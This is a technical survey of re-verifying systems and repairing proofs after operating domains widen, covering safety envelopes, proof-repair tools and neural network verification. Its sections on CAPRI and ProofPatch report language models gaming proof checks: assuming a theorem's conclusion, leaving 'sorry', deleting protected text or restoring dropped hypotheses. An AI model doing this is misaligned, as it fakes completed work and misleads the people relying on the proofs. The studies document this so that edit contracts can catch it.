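Operating domains for cars raise the same difficulty. Suppose a car always starts to brake 50 metres from a stationary obstacle. It can stop in time from up to 20 m/s if it brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and from up to about 28 m/s if it brakes at 8 m/s² or more. If the domain must be stated as a maximum speed and a minimum braking rate, the developer has to choose between allowing the higher speed and allowing the weaker braking of a wet road. A domain defined by v² ≤ 100b, where v is the speed and b is the braking rate, includes both cases. Whether a single widest domain exists can therefore depend on how the developer is allowed to state it.

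### Larger models and learned components

Even tiny systems have an enormous number of possible deviations. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026), Shih, Lim and colleagues calculate that a factory cell with one machine and room to store one part has 2¹⁰¹ of them. Most are physically meaningless, such as those in which the machine produces parts it never received. They asked two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to list the realistic extra transitions, then used a conventional model checker to test every combination of these.

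For the factory cell, GPT listed 18 transitions and the cell tolerated 15 of them together. It did not tolerate a part staying in storage after a command to unload it, because the controller then lets in another part and the storage overflows. Claude listed 26 transitions, which give about 67 million combinations, and the check did not finish within 24 hours.

The model checker ensures that the reported deviations are safe, but it cannot add transitions missing from a language model's list. For a communication protocol, manual inspection found 60 realistic transitions in Claude's list and 10 in GPT's, with only five in both, so GPT missed at least 55. An envelope calculated from GPT's list is correct, but a developer could not assume that the real environment stays inside it.

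Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error in a simulator, are even harder. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe deviations as changes to numerical parameters, such as how strongly a car responds to steering. They define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of parameter values for which every possible run meets the requirement. They consider the exact calculation intractable, so they search for the smallest change that causes a failure. An outer search selects parameter values, and an inner search looks for a run that fails under them.

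The method found failures in all six simulated systems that Zhang and colleagues tested. On a normalised scale, the nearest failure it found was 0.02 from the normal settings for a lunar lander and 0.26 for a cart balancing a pole. Such a failure sets an outer limit on any widening. Smaller changes may still be unsafe, because each search used about 10,000 simulations and could have missed a closer failure.

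With weakest assumptions, one can obtain a proof without analysing the neural network itself. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) lists contracts around the learned components as one of three approaches to such systems. The other two are verifying the network together with a model of its sensor and replacing both with a probabilistic model. Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to stay on a taxiway. They treated the camera and network as the conventional controller's environment and calculated which sequences of position estimates would keep the aircraft safe.

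If the airport wants to operate in fog, the images change, but the proof about the controller remains valid provided that the aircraft moves and responds as before, because the assumption about the estimates stays the same. The network may no longer satisfy that assumption, so this has to be checked again. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered it infeasible to prove formally that the network satisfies the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose checking the estimates with a runtime monitor instead. Since the aircraft may not know its true position, the monitor may have to rely on the estimates alone, which requires a stricter assumption and can trigger alarms in safe situations.

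## Repairing written proofs when a theorem's assumptions change

A developer can rerun a verifier or recompute a safety envelope whenever the operating domain changes. Updating a proof in a proof assistant takes more work, because a person or an AI system wrote it for one theorem and somebody has to edit it when that theorem changes.

Most such proofs are scripts, which are lists of commands called tactics. Each tactic runs a small search that replaces the current goal with simpler ones, and the proof is finished when no goals are left. The proof assistant compiles the script into a proof term, an argument with every step spelled out, and the kernel checks the term. Scripts are short because the tactics fill in the details, but this also makes them fragile, since a search that succeeded on the old goal may fail on a slightly different one.

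### Broken proofs and false theorems

In the earlier example, a controller halves a number x at each step, and a disturbance w, with |w| ≤ 1, is then added. Suppose the proof contains a lemma that if |x| ≤ 2, then |x/2 + w| ≤ 2. The script bounds |x/2| and |w| by 1 each, then adds the bounds. The main theorem, that x never reaches 3, follows from the lemma.

If the developer loosens the limit on w to 1.2, the script fails where it bounds w by 1. The lemma is now false, but the main theorem is still true, and replacing the 2 in the lemma with 2.4 repairs the proof. If the developer loosens the limit to 1.6, the script fails at the same step, but no repair exists because the main theorem is now false. Starting from 1, the disturbance can push x to 2.1, 2.65, 2.925 and then 3.0625.

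A failed step therefore does not reveal whether the theorem is still true. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, describe a tool for Lean that helps to find out. A reviewer selects a hypothesis to drop or weaken, and the tool tests the altered theorem in a separate copy of the file:

1. It replays the original proof. If the proof still works, it never used the part that changed.
2. It runs nine automatic provers on the altered theorem, in case a different proof exists.
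3. It tries to prove the theorem's negation, and tests random values in search of a counterexample.

One of their examples is the theorem that n − m + m = n for natural numbers with m ≤ n. Without the condition m ≤ n, the original proof fails and random testing finds the counterexample n = 0 and m = 1. Lean rounds negative results up to zero when it subtracts natural numbers, so the left side is 1. Another theorem states that n ≤ n² if n is a natural number and 0 ≤ n. Its original proof also fails without the condition 0 ≤ n, but the theorem is still true because natural numbers are never negative, and an automatic prover finds a new proof.

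A typical test takes 0.4 seconds on the tool's small example project. For harder theorems, all the attempts may fail. If only the replay has failed, the tool warns the reviewer that the theorem may still hold without the hypothesis.

Changing a definition can break a proof even if every theorem keeps its meaning. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using lists in Coq. A list is either empty or an element placed in front of another list, and a proof by induction treats these two cases in the order the definition gives them. If a developer swaps that order, the proof script applies the tactics for empty lists to non-empty ones and fails. Reordering the script's six lines is not enough to repair it, because some tactics also name their arguments in the old order.

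### Extracting a patch from one repaired proof

A single change to a library often breaks many proofs in a similar way. When a Coq developer redefined the conversion from integers to real numbers, 18 proofs in the standard library broke, along with many in other projects. PUMPKIN PATCH, a 2018 extension of Coq, uses one repair to generate others. It works on proof terms rather than scripts because identical scripts can produce different terms.

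Consider a theorem that if n ≤ m and m ≤ p, then n ≤ p + 1. A developer strengthens the conclusion to n ≤ p, and proofs that relied on the old conclusion stop working. The tool proceeds as follows:

1. The developer supplies the old proof and a repaired one.
2. The tool compares the two theorems to work out what a patch must prove. Here the patch must turn n ≤ p back into n ≤ p + 1.
3. It compares the proof terms and looks for a fragment that does this in one place. In this example it finds a step from n ≤ m to n ≤ m + 1.
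4. It generalises the fragment by replacing m with a variable, and then substitutes p.
5. Coq checks the result, which the developer can use wherever the same change broke a proof.

In a set of 50 pairs of small proofs, most of them designed to test its limits, the tool found patches for 33. The slowest successful search took 48 milliseconds. The prototype could handle a new bound in a hypothesis, but not changes that add, remove or reorder hypotheses.

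One test of the tool used a real change to the verified compiler CompCert. Its developers changed the condition defining machine integers from 0 ≤ v < M to −1 < v < M. This did not widen the domain, because no integer lies strictly between −1 and 0. The tool found a patch that derives the old condition from the new one, and the patch fixed another broken proof. If the new condition had been −2 < v < M, it would have admitted −1, and no such patch could have existed.

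The same obstacle arises whenever an operating domain gains new inputs. Proofs that cite the widened theorem are easy to repair, because anything that satisfies the old assumption also satisfies the new one. Reusing the old proof to establish the widened theorem would require the reverse, that anything satisfying the new assumption also satisfies the old one, and this is false for every added input. A patch of this kind can therefore repair proofs that cite the theorem, but somebody must prove the wider theorem first.

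### Carrying proofs across equivalent types

Ringer, Porter and colleagues built Pumpkin Pi to handle changes in the structure of data. It requires an equivalence between the old and new types, meaning a pair of functions that convert values between them and undo each other. For the two versions of the list type, each function swaps the two cases.

The developer describes the equivalence or, for four classes of change, can let the tool find it. The tool then rewrites the proof term. Wherever the old term builds a list or uses induction on one, the new term performs the corresponding step with the new type. Finally, the tool turns the new term into a suggested script that people can read and maintain. A single command can repair Coq's whole list module. The developer can then delete the old type, because the repaired proofs no longer refer to it.

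Ringer and colleagues describe the result as proving the same theorem in the same way, up to the equivalence. Widening the domain requires a different theorem. If a sensor reading grows from 8 bits to 10, the number of possible values rises from 256 to 1,024, so no equivalence can match the old values one to one with the new ones. With real numbers, an equivalence may exist but be useless. Multiplying by 1.5 matches the speeds from 0 to 20 m/s with those from 0 to 30 m/s, but carrying a braking proof across this equivalence would only restate the old theorem in different units and prove nothing new about a car that travels at 30 m/s.

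Pumpkin Pi can still handle some widening, and other changes that add information, if the developer can express the change as an equivalence between suitable combined types. For example, a developer could describe the wider domain as the old domain together with a separate set of added cases. The tool could then carry over the proof for the old domain, but the developer would still have to prove the property for the added cases. Similarly, when lists become lists of a fixed length, the developer has to prove facts about the lengths, and the tool does the remaining work.

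### Repair with language models

Language models can generate a new proof instead of transforming an old one, so they do not need an equivalence. Two studies from 2026 measured different parts of the problem. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) changed only how programs were written. They started from 185 small Lean programs and produced 458 variants, each proved in Lean to always give the same result as its original. They then checked the original proofs against the variants, leaving the proofs and specifications unchanged.

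Some of the proofs came with the benchmark, and three language models trained to prove theorems wrote the others. All of them still worked after a trivial rewrite that names the program's result before returning it. After structural rewrites that moved part or all of a program into a separate helper function, an average of only 4.3% of the supplied proofs and between 13.3% and 26.8% of the models' proofs still worked. A typical script unfolds the definition of the main function, which exposes only a call to the helper, and cannot continue.

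Most of these failures could be repaired with a small edit. Of 142 structural failures, 139 were eligible for a repair that adds the helper's name to an existing tactic, and the repair worked for 109 of them. The median edit changed two tokens on one line. Mandiga and Li had specified the three possible edits in advance, so no language model wrote the repairs. The edits worked for 51 of 54 eligible failures among the supplied proofs, and for 58 of 85 among the models' proofs.

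No style of proof survived every kind of rewrite. Proofs with an explicit step stating that the function call equals the function's body survived structural rewrites in all six programs where they occurred, compared with 6 of 31 for other styles. When the rewrite changed the body itself, for example by swapping the two sides of an addition, these proofs failed in all three programs where they occurred. The samples are small, but they suggest that nobody can make a proof robust without knowing which change will come.

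None of these rewrites changed a theorem's truth or its operating domain. The 109 repairs therefore make proof repair look easier than it is likely to be when the domain is widened, since widening may require a new invariant.

Rinard (2026) studied more extensive repairs in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*. The compiler, Axon, translates programs into assembly code. A coding agent wrote both the compiler and its Lean proofs under human supervision. Axon's optimisation steps are unverified, but each produces a certificate describing how the optimised program corresponds to the original. A checker tests 31 conditions on the certificate and discards the optimisation if any fails. The central theorem about the checker is that whenever it accepts a certificate, the optimised program refines the original.

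Rinard's system, ACDC, generates random test programs, records the rejected certificates and prompts a coding agent to eliminate the cause. In the main series of tests, it ran 4,800 programs and made 13 repairs, after which four hours of testing produced no further rejections. Six repairs changed only an optimisation step or its certificates, not the proofs. The other seven changed the checker, and each required changes to the checker's correctness proof.

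The checker repairs come close to widening a domain. One of the 31 conditions protects against new divisions by zero. It required the dividend to correspond to a variable in the original program, which was stricter than necessary because only the divisor matters. The repaired checker also accepts a dividend known to be constant. The central theorem's wording is unchanged, but it now covers more certificates, so its proof had to cover them too. The repair added 7 lines of code and 29 lines of specification and proof, and took the agent 42 minutes.

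Together, the seven checker repairs added 111 lines of code and 523 lines of specification and proof. They took about six hours, and the model would have cost about $110 at list prices, including $43.54 for the most expensive repair. These figures cover only the sessions that produced a working repair.

Another of ACDC's repairs corrected part of the world model. Axon's description of the processor compared floating-point numbers as if they were integers, which reversed the order of negative numbers. The agent replaced the comparison rule, restated an axiom about it and rewrote 24 lines of proof. The main theorems kept their wording, but they now apply to a model that matches the real processor more closely.

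Rinard inspected the repairs for signs that the agent had tailored them to the tests, and found none. In one case, however, the agent chose a cautious repair that preserved the guarantee but made the compiler do less than before. An optimisation that moves calculations out of loops was correct, but its certificate was wrong for certain programs. The agent made the compiler skip the optimisation for those programs instead of correcting the certificate.

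### What repairs cost in labour

In 1977, critics of program verification argued that there was no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. The history of seL4 gives a more varied picture. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, reported what it had cost to update the proofs after three changes:

| Change to the kernel | Size of the change | Effort to verify it |
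|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered about 12% of the existing prototype code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the effort spent until then |
| A new kind of single-use access right | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

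Small optimisations that did not affect the kernel's visible behaviour always took little effort to verify again. The single-use access right took a lot of effort for its size because it broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. The team had to change those invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. All three changes modified the system itself, so none is a pure case of widening, but they suggest that the effort depends more on the number of invariants affected than on the number of lines changed. The proofs have kept growing, to more than a million lines by 2021.

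AI has since greatly reduced the effort of writing a first proof. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that would have made the theorems false. This work is not directly comparable to seL4's 20 person-years, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, whereas the library proofs cover particular security properties, such as the absence of memory errors.

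Some of the library proofs also have a limited operating domain, because they cover inputs only up to a set size. One of them establishes that no input up to that size can make certain single-threaded test programs crash with a memory error. The programs are built from a library for RISC-V, an open processor design.

Suppose such a limit were 64 bytes and a developer wanted to raise it to 128. If the old proof examined a program's steps one by one up to the limit, the developer would have to extend it through all the additional steps, and do the same for every later increase. If the proof used an invariant of the loop that reads the input, the input's size might hardly matter, and the developer might be able to remove the limit altogether. Finding that invariant could take more effort than the original proof did, but nobody would have to repeat it for the next increase.

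### Repairs that bring back the old domain

The easiest way to repair a proof after its domain is widened is to narrow the domain again. Suppose a theorem states that a car stops in time on every admissible road, and a developer breaks the proof by redefining "admissible" to require braking of only 4 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² achieved on dry roads. A language model with access to the whole file could add the old requirement as an assumption or restore the old definition. The file would then pass every check and the theorem would keep its name, but it would again cover only dry roads.

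In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) asked a version of GPT-5.6 to repair 12 broken proofs in Isabelle. In one case, the model changed the theorem by adding its conclusion as an assumption, which made the proof trivial. Isabelle correctly accepted the new proof as valid, since any statement follows from itself.

CAPRI, their repair system, therefore accepts a repair only if Isabelle accepts the proof and a separate program confirms that the model changed only what the developer allowed. The developer writes this permission as an edit contract (unrelated to the contracts between components discussed elsewhere), which names the theorem to be repaired and the region that may change. Everything outside that region must stay byte-for-byte identical. The contract also forbids commands such as "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a theorem without a proof.

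In 180 runs, Isabelle accepted 144 final results, six of which violated their contracts. In one, the model had added an assumption, and in the other five it had deleted protected text near the proof. All six came from setups in which the model could edit the whole file and try up to four times. When the model could return only the body of the proof, it produced no violations and repaired 29 of 36 cases, only two fewer than the corresponding setup with access to the whole file. The benchmark is small and comes from the researchers' own projects, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

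However, restricting edits to the proof body could block a legitimate repair after widening. In the example with the halved number, the developer had to replace 2 with 2.4 in the statement of a lemma. Woodcock and colleagues recommend that developers explicitly extend the contract when a task needs a new lemma or a changed definition. A suitable contract here would protect the main theorem, including its new limit on the disturbance and its unsafe region, but allow changes to the lemma.

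Without such protection, small changes can accumulate. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) examined their own project on a controller for two connected water tanks. They started with nine files and ten unproved statements, and used ChatGPT to help find the proofs. The project grew to 16 files, which Isabelle accepted without any gaps. When they compared it with their original outline, they found that 16 of the 100 original definitions and theorems had changed materially.

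The main theorem was supposed to show that the controller meets four requirements: the tanks never overflow, the water settles at a new target level within a set time, it stays there, and the system performs acceptably for a large enough share of the time. The finished version proved only the first requirement and assumed the other three, although its name still suggested a complete guarantee.

Other changes affected the operating domain directly. Four made the safety argument sounder but restricted the tanks and parameter values it covered. The definition of safety had also changed, so a tank filled exactly to capacity now counted as safe. Some of the changes were necessary because the original outline had left out conditions that the proofs needed. But nobody had decided to make them, and a user of the final theorem could not tell that the guarantee had narrowed.

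Woodcock and colleagues then rebuilt the project in its original nine files, with an edit contract for each of the ten statements. They proved all ten, using what they had learned from the larger version. The new main theorem derives all four requirements from a detailed description of how the system behaves over time. The team has not yet proved that the tanks, sensors and controller always behave as described, and recorded this as a separate open task.

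A contract that compares the text of theorems can miss a change to a function they refer to. In an example from ProofPatch, a function called clamp moves a number into the range between a lower and an upper limit. Someone rewrites it so that it gives a different result when the lower limit exceeds the upper one. Every proof in the file still works and every theorem's text is unchanged, but the theorems about clamp now describe a different function.

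ProofPatch therefore stores a fingerprint of each reviewed theorem, in the fully expanded form that Lean checks, and fingerprints of all the project's definitions that the theorem's statement depends on. If any of these fingerprints changes, the tool sends the theorem back to a reviewer. Developers can also lock a theorem's statement or the body of a definition, and the tool rejects an edit unless Lean confirms that the locked part is still equivalent to the original. A lock on a theorem does not cover the definitions it uses, so in the clamp example only a lock on the function itself would block the edit. Che and colleagues tested the fingerprints on 229 pairs of successive versions of files from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. They treated all 12,898 theorems in the earlier versions as reviewed, and the tool sent 118 of them back. Methods that compared only text either missed at least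 38 of these or sent back at least 13 times as many theorems.

They also tested how a language model responds when asked to prove a theorem that may be false. In 50 tasks, they altered a theorem, for example by dropping a hypothesis, locked the new statement and asked the model Qwen3.5-122B for a proof. In 100 runs, the model usually gave up. It found a valid proof 11 times, in cases where the altered theorem was still true. Four times it left a "sorry" in the file, and once it restored the missing hypothesis, a repair that would undo a widening of the domain. The tool rejected all five files. When the instructions forbade the model to give up, the number of rejected files rose to eight.

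Locking a statement prevents changes to it but does not establish that it describes the right domain. In a further test on 1,527 formal statements, the tool looked for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. It flagged 47 statements as faulty, and human labelers agreed on 45 of them. It found only about one in twenty of the statements that the labelers considered faulty, because most of those were true and consistent but did not express the intended claim. The labelers had judged the two disputed statements correct, but both are false for n = 0, the one value that their domains should have excluded.

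## Re-verifying an unchanged neural network on a larger input set

Rerunning a verifier takes little human labour, but on a larger input set it can take more computing time than the original run. In 2020, Cheng and Yan knew of no earlier method designed for such reruns. They worked out conditions under which a verifier can skip most of the network if the developer has kept certain by-products of the old proof.

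### The problem and the by-products

Let the network f consist of n layers, which compute the functions g₁ to gₙ one after another. An earlier run has established that f(x) lies in the safe set D_out for every input x in D_in. The problem is to decide whether the same is true for every x in D_in together with Δ_in, while f and D_out stay as they were. Besides the old run's conclusion, Cheng and Yan draw on three by-products:

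- State abstractions are sets S₁ to Sₙ, one for each layer. S₁ contains every value that the first layer can produce on D_in, each later layer maps all of the previous set into its own, and Sₙ lies inside D_out.
- A Lipschitz constant ℓ limits how strongly the output reacts to the input. If the input moves by a distance d, the output moves by at most ℓd.
- A network abstraction is a simpler network whose possible outputs on D_in include all those of the original. It helps mainly when the weights have changed.

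Of the conditions on the state abstractions, only the one on S₁ involves the inputs. If the third layer maps S₂ into S₃, it does so for any operating domain, and a Lipschitz constant that holds for all possible inputs does not depend on the domain either. These facts therefore remain true when the domain is widened. They also cover more than the old theorem needed, because a state abstraction usually includes values that the network never produces on D_in.

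### Landing inside the old bounds

Suppose the first two layers still map every input in the enlarged set into S₂. The old proof showed that the remaining layers turn every value in S₂ into a safe output, so the network is safe on the whole enlarged set. The verifier has to analyse only the first two layers, however many the network has.

Repeating the old calculation with wider inputs will usually give a set larger than S₂. But S₂ is often larger than necessary, so a more precise method may find that the true values still fit inside it. Cheng and Yan chose two layers for this check because rough methods can lose precision after two nonlinear layers, and a more precise method may recover it.

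The example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of whose ranges widens from [−1, 1] to [−1, 1.1]. The rough method is interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for each unit by combining the extremes of its inputs.

| Unit | Formula | Rough range, old inputs | Rough range, wider inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3.1 |
| n₂ | ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂) | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3.1 |
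| n₃ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.1 |
| n₄ | ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃) | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12.4 |

The stored bound for n₄ is 12 and the new rough bound is 12.4, so the rough method cannot confirm that the old proof still applies. Cheng and Yan therefore encode the two layers as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The exact maximum of n₄ is 6.2, which is below 12, so the old proof covers the enlarged domain.

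The rough bound is so much higher because interval arithmetic adds the maxima of n₁ and n₂, although no single input produces both. Each can reach 3.1, but n₁ does so only at x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = −1, and n₂ only at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.1. Their sum never exceeds 3.1, which alone gives n₄ ≤ 2 × 3.1 = 6.2.

Joint limits of this kind take a lot of computation for a whole network. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a few selected units. On small networks that classify handwritten digits, this let the verifier Marabou solve 49% more queries and cut its running time by 17%. A two-layer check needs this kind of precision, although they did not study widening.

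The stored bound in the example also covers a much larger extension. If the lower limits stay at −1 and both upper limits rise to u, the exact maximum of n₄ is 4 + 2u, so the bound of 12 holds for u up to 4.

If the values leave S₂, the verifier can compute new, larger sets and check at each later layer whether the values are back inside the old abstraction. Once they are, the old proof covers the remaining layers. Suppose the upper limits rise to 5, so that n₄ can reach 14, and the only unit that receives n₄ computes ReLU(n₄ − 15). This unit outputs zero for every n₄ up to 15, so the larger range of n₄ does not affect its output. If the other units in the third layer also stay within their old bounds, the verifier can stop there.

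### Which bounds are worth storing

Tight bounds make the first proof easier but leave less room to widen the input set later. The ideal S₂ for reuse would contain every value from which the remaining layers produce a safe output. Finding it means working backwards from the safe outputs to all the values that lead to them. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that doing this exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-complete problem.

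The same obstacle applies to the input domain itself. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves that certified input regions can be merged freely, so a network has a single largest region, consisting of all inputs with an acceptable output. The controllers discussed earlier, by contrast, can have several maximal safety envelopes. But a developer can usually only approximate the network's largest region.

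The stored sets must also form a chain, in which every value in one set leads into the next, even if the original inputs never produce that value. Many modern verifiers do not produce such chains. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that CROWN, a widely used method, expresses bounds as linear functions of the network's inputs, which keeps track of how values depend on one another. In the example, such a method might find the correct old maximum of 6 for n₄, although the separate ranges of n₁, n₂ and n₃ allow 12. If the verifier obtained its later bounds the same way, a value in S₂ that the old inputs never produced could lead outside S₃. Before reusing such bounds, the developer has to prove separately that everything in S₂ leads to a safe output.

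Other shapes can keep some of these dependencies within the chain. One is the zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as all the points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. If x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1, the pair (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) fills a diamond. A zonotope describes this diamond exactly, whereas the smallest box around it has twice the area.

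*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) cuts a network into a chain of parts and uses an existing verifier to bound each part's output. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the method runs sample inputs through the part, guesses a range between the sampled values and the loose bounds, and has the verifier check it.

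In one illustration, the loose range for an intermediate value is −5 to 5, and the samples fall between −2 and 2. The method tries −3 to 3, but the verifier can confirm only −4 to 4. This is enough to prove the property for the next part, so the refinement stops. Duong and colleagues did not test larger input sets, but by Cheng and Yan's reasoning, a developer who widened this network's inputs would need to repeat only the first part's proof, as long as all of that part's outputs stayed within the ranges already confirmed.

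### Limiting the change in the output

The Lipschitz rule requires no new analysis of the network's layers. Let κ be a distance such that every added input lies within κ of some old input. By the definition of ℓ, the outputs for those two inputs differ by at most ℓκ. All old outputs lie in Sₙ, so all new ones lie within ℓκ of Sₙ. If every point within ℓκ of Sₙ is in D_out, the network is safe on the enlarged domain.

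In Cheng and Yan's example, two inputs each range from 1 to 2, and the developer extends both ranges to 0.99 through 2.01. The farthest new inputs are at the corners, about 0.014 from the old domain, which Cheng and Yan round up to 0.02. The network's Lipschitz constant is 100, so its output can change by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2. The old outputs lay between 1 and 8, so the new ones lie between −1 and 10. That is within the safe range of −10 to 10, so the property still holds.

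This extension uses up the whole margin at the upper end. In general, the permitted distance is the output's safety margin divided by ℓ, so a large ℓ allows only a small extension. The simplest way to estimate ℓ is to multiply the constants of the individual layers. If each of ten layers can at most triple a distance, the estimate is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and a margin of 2 permits a distance of only about 0.00003.

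The limit is stricter still when the network has many inputs. If each of n inputs can move by δ, a corner of the new domain is √n · δ away from the old one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Even with a constant of 100 and a margin of 2, each number could change by only about 0.00005.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) reports that training a network to have a small Lipschitz constant reduces accuracy and still certifies only very small distances. A constant valid only near the added inputs may be much smaller than one for the whole input space, but the verifier would have to recompute it for each extension. The rule is therefore best suited to small corrections, such as a sensor range that turns out slightly wider than its data sheet stated.

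### The vehicle experiment

Cheng and Yan tested the reuse of state abstractions on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that follows a lane on a race track. Its network receives a camera image and outputs a single number, which determines the point in the image the vehicle should steer towards. Verifiers at the time could not handle the whole network, so Cheng and Yan left out the convolutional layers, which extract visual features from the image, and verified only the layers after them.

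The operating domain was therefore a range for each extracted feature, from the lowest to the highest value in the data set plus a buffer. While the vehicle drove around the track, a monitor checked each image's features against these ranges. If a value fell outside its range, the monitor recorded the wider range for the next verification.

For the reruns, Cheng and Yan divided the verified layers into two parts. If the outputs of the first part stayed within the stored bounds on the enlarged domain, the verifier could stop there. On four successive versions of the network, the reruns took 5.27%, 0.72%, 0.16% and 1.34% of the time of a full verification of the same version.

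The property held in all four cases and the verifier never needed a full rerun, so these results cover only successful reuse. Cheng and Yan report the ratios but not how the ratios depend on the size of the extension. The added values came from further driving on the same track. Fog or snow could push many features far outside their ranges at once, and the first part's outputs would then be much less likely to stay within the stored bounds.

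The guarantee also starts from the extracted features rather than the camera image. It holds whenever the convolutional layers' output is in range, but nobody proved that images of a wet track produce such output. Only the monitor checks this, one image at a time. Giving each feature its own range is also a crude way to describe what a camera sees. When an image extends one feature's range, the new domain includes every combination of the new values with the permitted values of all other features, and most of these combinations may correspond to no real image.

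### When no rule applies

A network may be safe on the larger domain even if it fails all these checks. Cheng and Yan describe further steps for retrained networks that also work for an unchanged one. The verifier first enlarges the stored set that no longer fits and follows the extra values forward to see whether a later layer maps them back into its stored set. If none does, it checks whether any permitted input can produce the extra values or whether they appear only because the bounds are loose. In the worst case, the mismatch appears at the first layer, no stored set is useful, and the verifier must analyse the whole network again. If an added input is unsafe, no reuse rule can prove the network safe, and the developer needs a search that can find the counterexample.

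Much of what an exact solver derives during its search becomes invalid on a larger domain, which limits what can be stored for reuse. A mixed-integer program represents the two cases of an unstable ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1. To save time, the solver first allows fractions and then adds cuts, which are inequalities that exclude some fractional solutions but no genuine ones. Cheng and Yan observe that cuts become invalid when the domain grows. The larger domain adds genuine solutions, which an old cut may exclude. If an excluded solution is a counterexample, a solver that kept the cut could miss it and report an unsafe network as safe.

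The example network shows how a fact learned on the original input set can fail on a larger one. Suppose both inputs originally ran from 0 to 1. Then the units n₁ and n₂ could never both be positive, and a verifier could record this to avoid examining that case again. Once the inputs run from −1 to 1, the recorded fact no longer holds, because both units equal 1 at x₁ = x₂ = −1. The straight lines that enclose an unstable ReLU can also fail outside the range they were computed for. When the ReLU's input x runs from −1 to 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. At x = 1.5 this line gives 1.25, which is below the ReLU's output of 1.5.

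Learned conflicts carry over to smaller domains. Elsaleh and colleagues reused them in searches for the distance at which a decision changes, cutting the average time per search from 316 to 234 seconds. A developer who expects several extensions could try the widest domain first, since even an unsuccessful attempt can produce conflicts that speed up verification on smaller domains.

Errors in stored bounds would affect every later extension that relied on them, so it matters whether anyone has checked them. In the 2026 competition for network verifiers, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winning tool and 94 from the fourth-place tool. The competition requires a counterexample when a tool reports a violation, but does not yet require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property holds. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a checker in Lean that accepts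 bounds only if they are valid for the stated input region, which prevents a developer from accidentally using bounds for a smaller region to support a claim about a larger one.

The developer can also weaken the property. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, group a network's outputs by how serious it would be to confuse them. In one example, a network scores road signs and reports the one with the highest score. For a disturbed image, the verifier finds that "stop" scores between 1 and 3 and "yield" between 2 and 4, so it cannot tell which one the network will report. If all other signs score lower, however, the network is certain to report one of these two, and a car could slow down in either case. This weaker guarantee might hold in fog even if the exact one holds only in clear weather.

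### How large a network verifiers can handle

The value of reusing a proof depends on how much computation a full rerun takes, which has fallen for small and medium-sized networks. The winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported on eight teams. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also reduced the number of cases in branch and bound by as much as 96% on some problems.

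Most of the competition's image problems, however, concern tiny changes to a single image, which is very different from adding a new kind of weather. One set considers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The vision transformers, from the same family of networks as current language models, have at most 76,000 parameters, and their problems let each colour value change by only 1/255 of its range. An object detector based on YOLO has a much smaller core than the original and receives images of 52 by 52 pixels. Problems that cover an entire domain use even smaller networks. One set requires a safety certificate to be correct for every state in a bounded space of two to six variables, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

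Verification can be difficult even for networks trained to make it easy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such image classifiers, with 10,000 problems per classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The winning verifier left 5% of all problems undecided, and 14% of those for the worst network. Another of the six classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 66% as both correct and stable under changes of up to 2/255.

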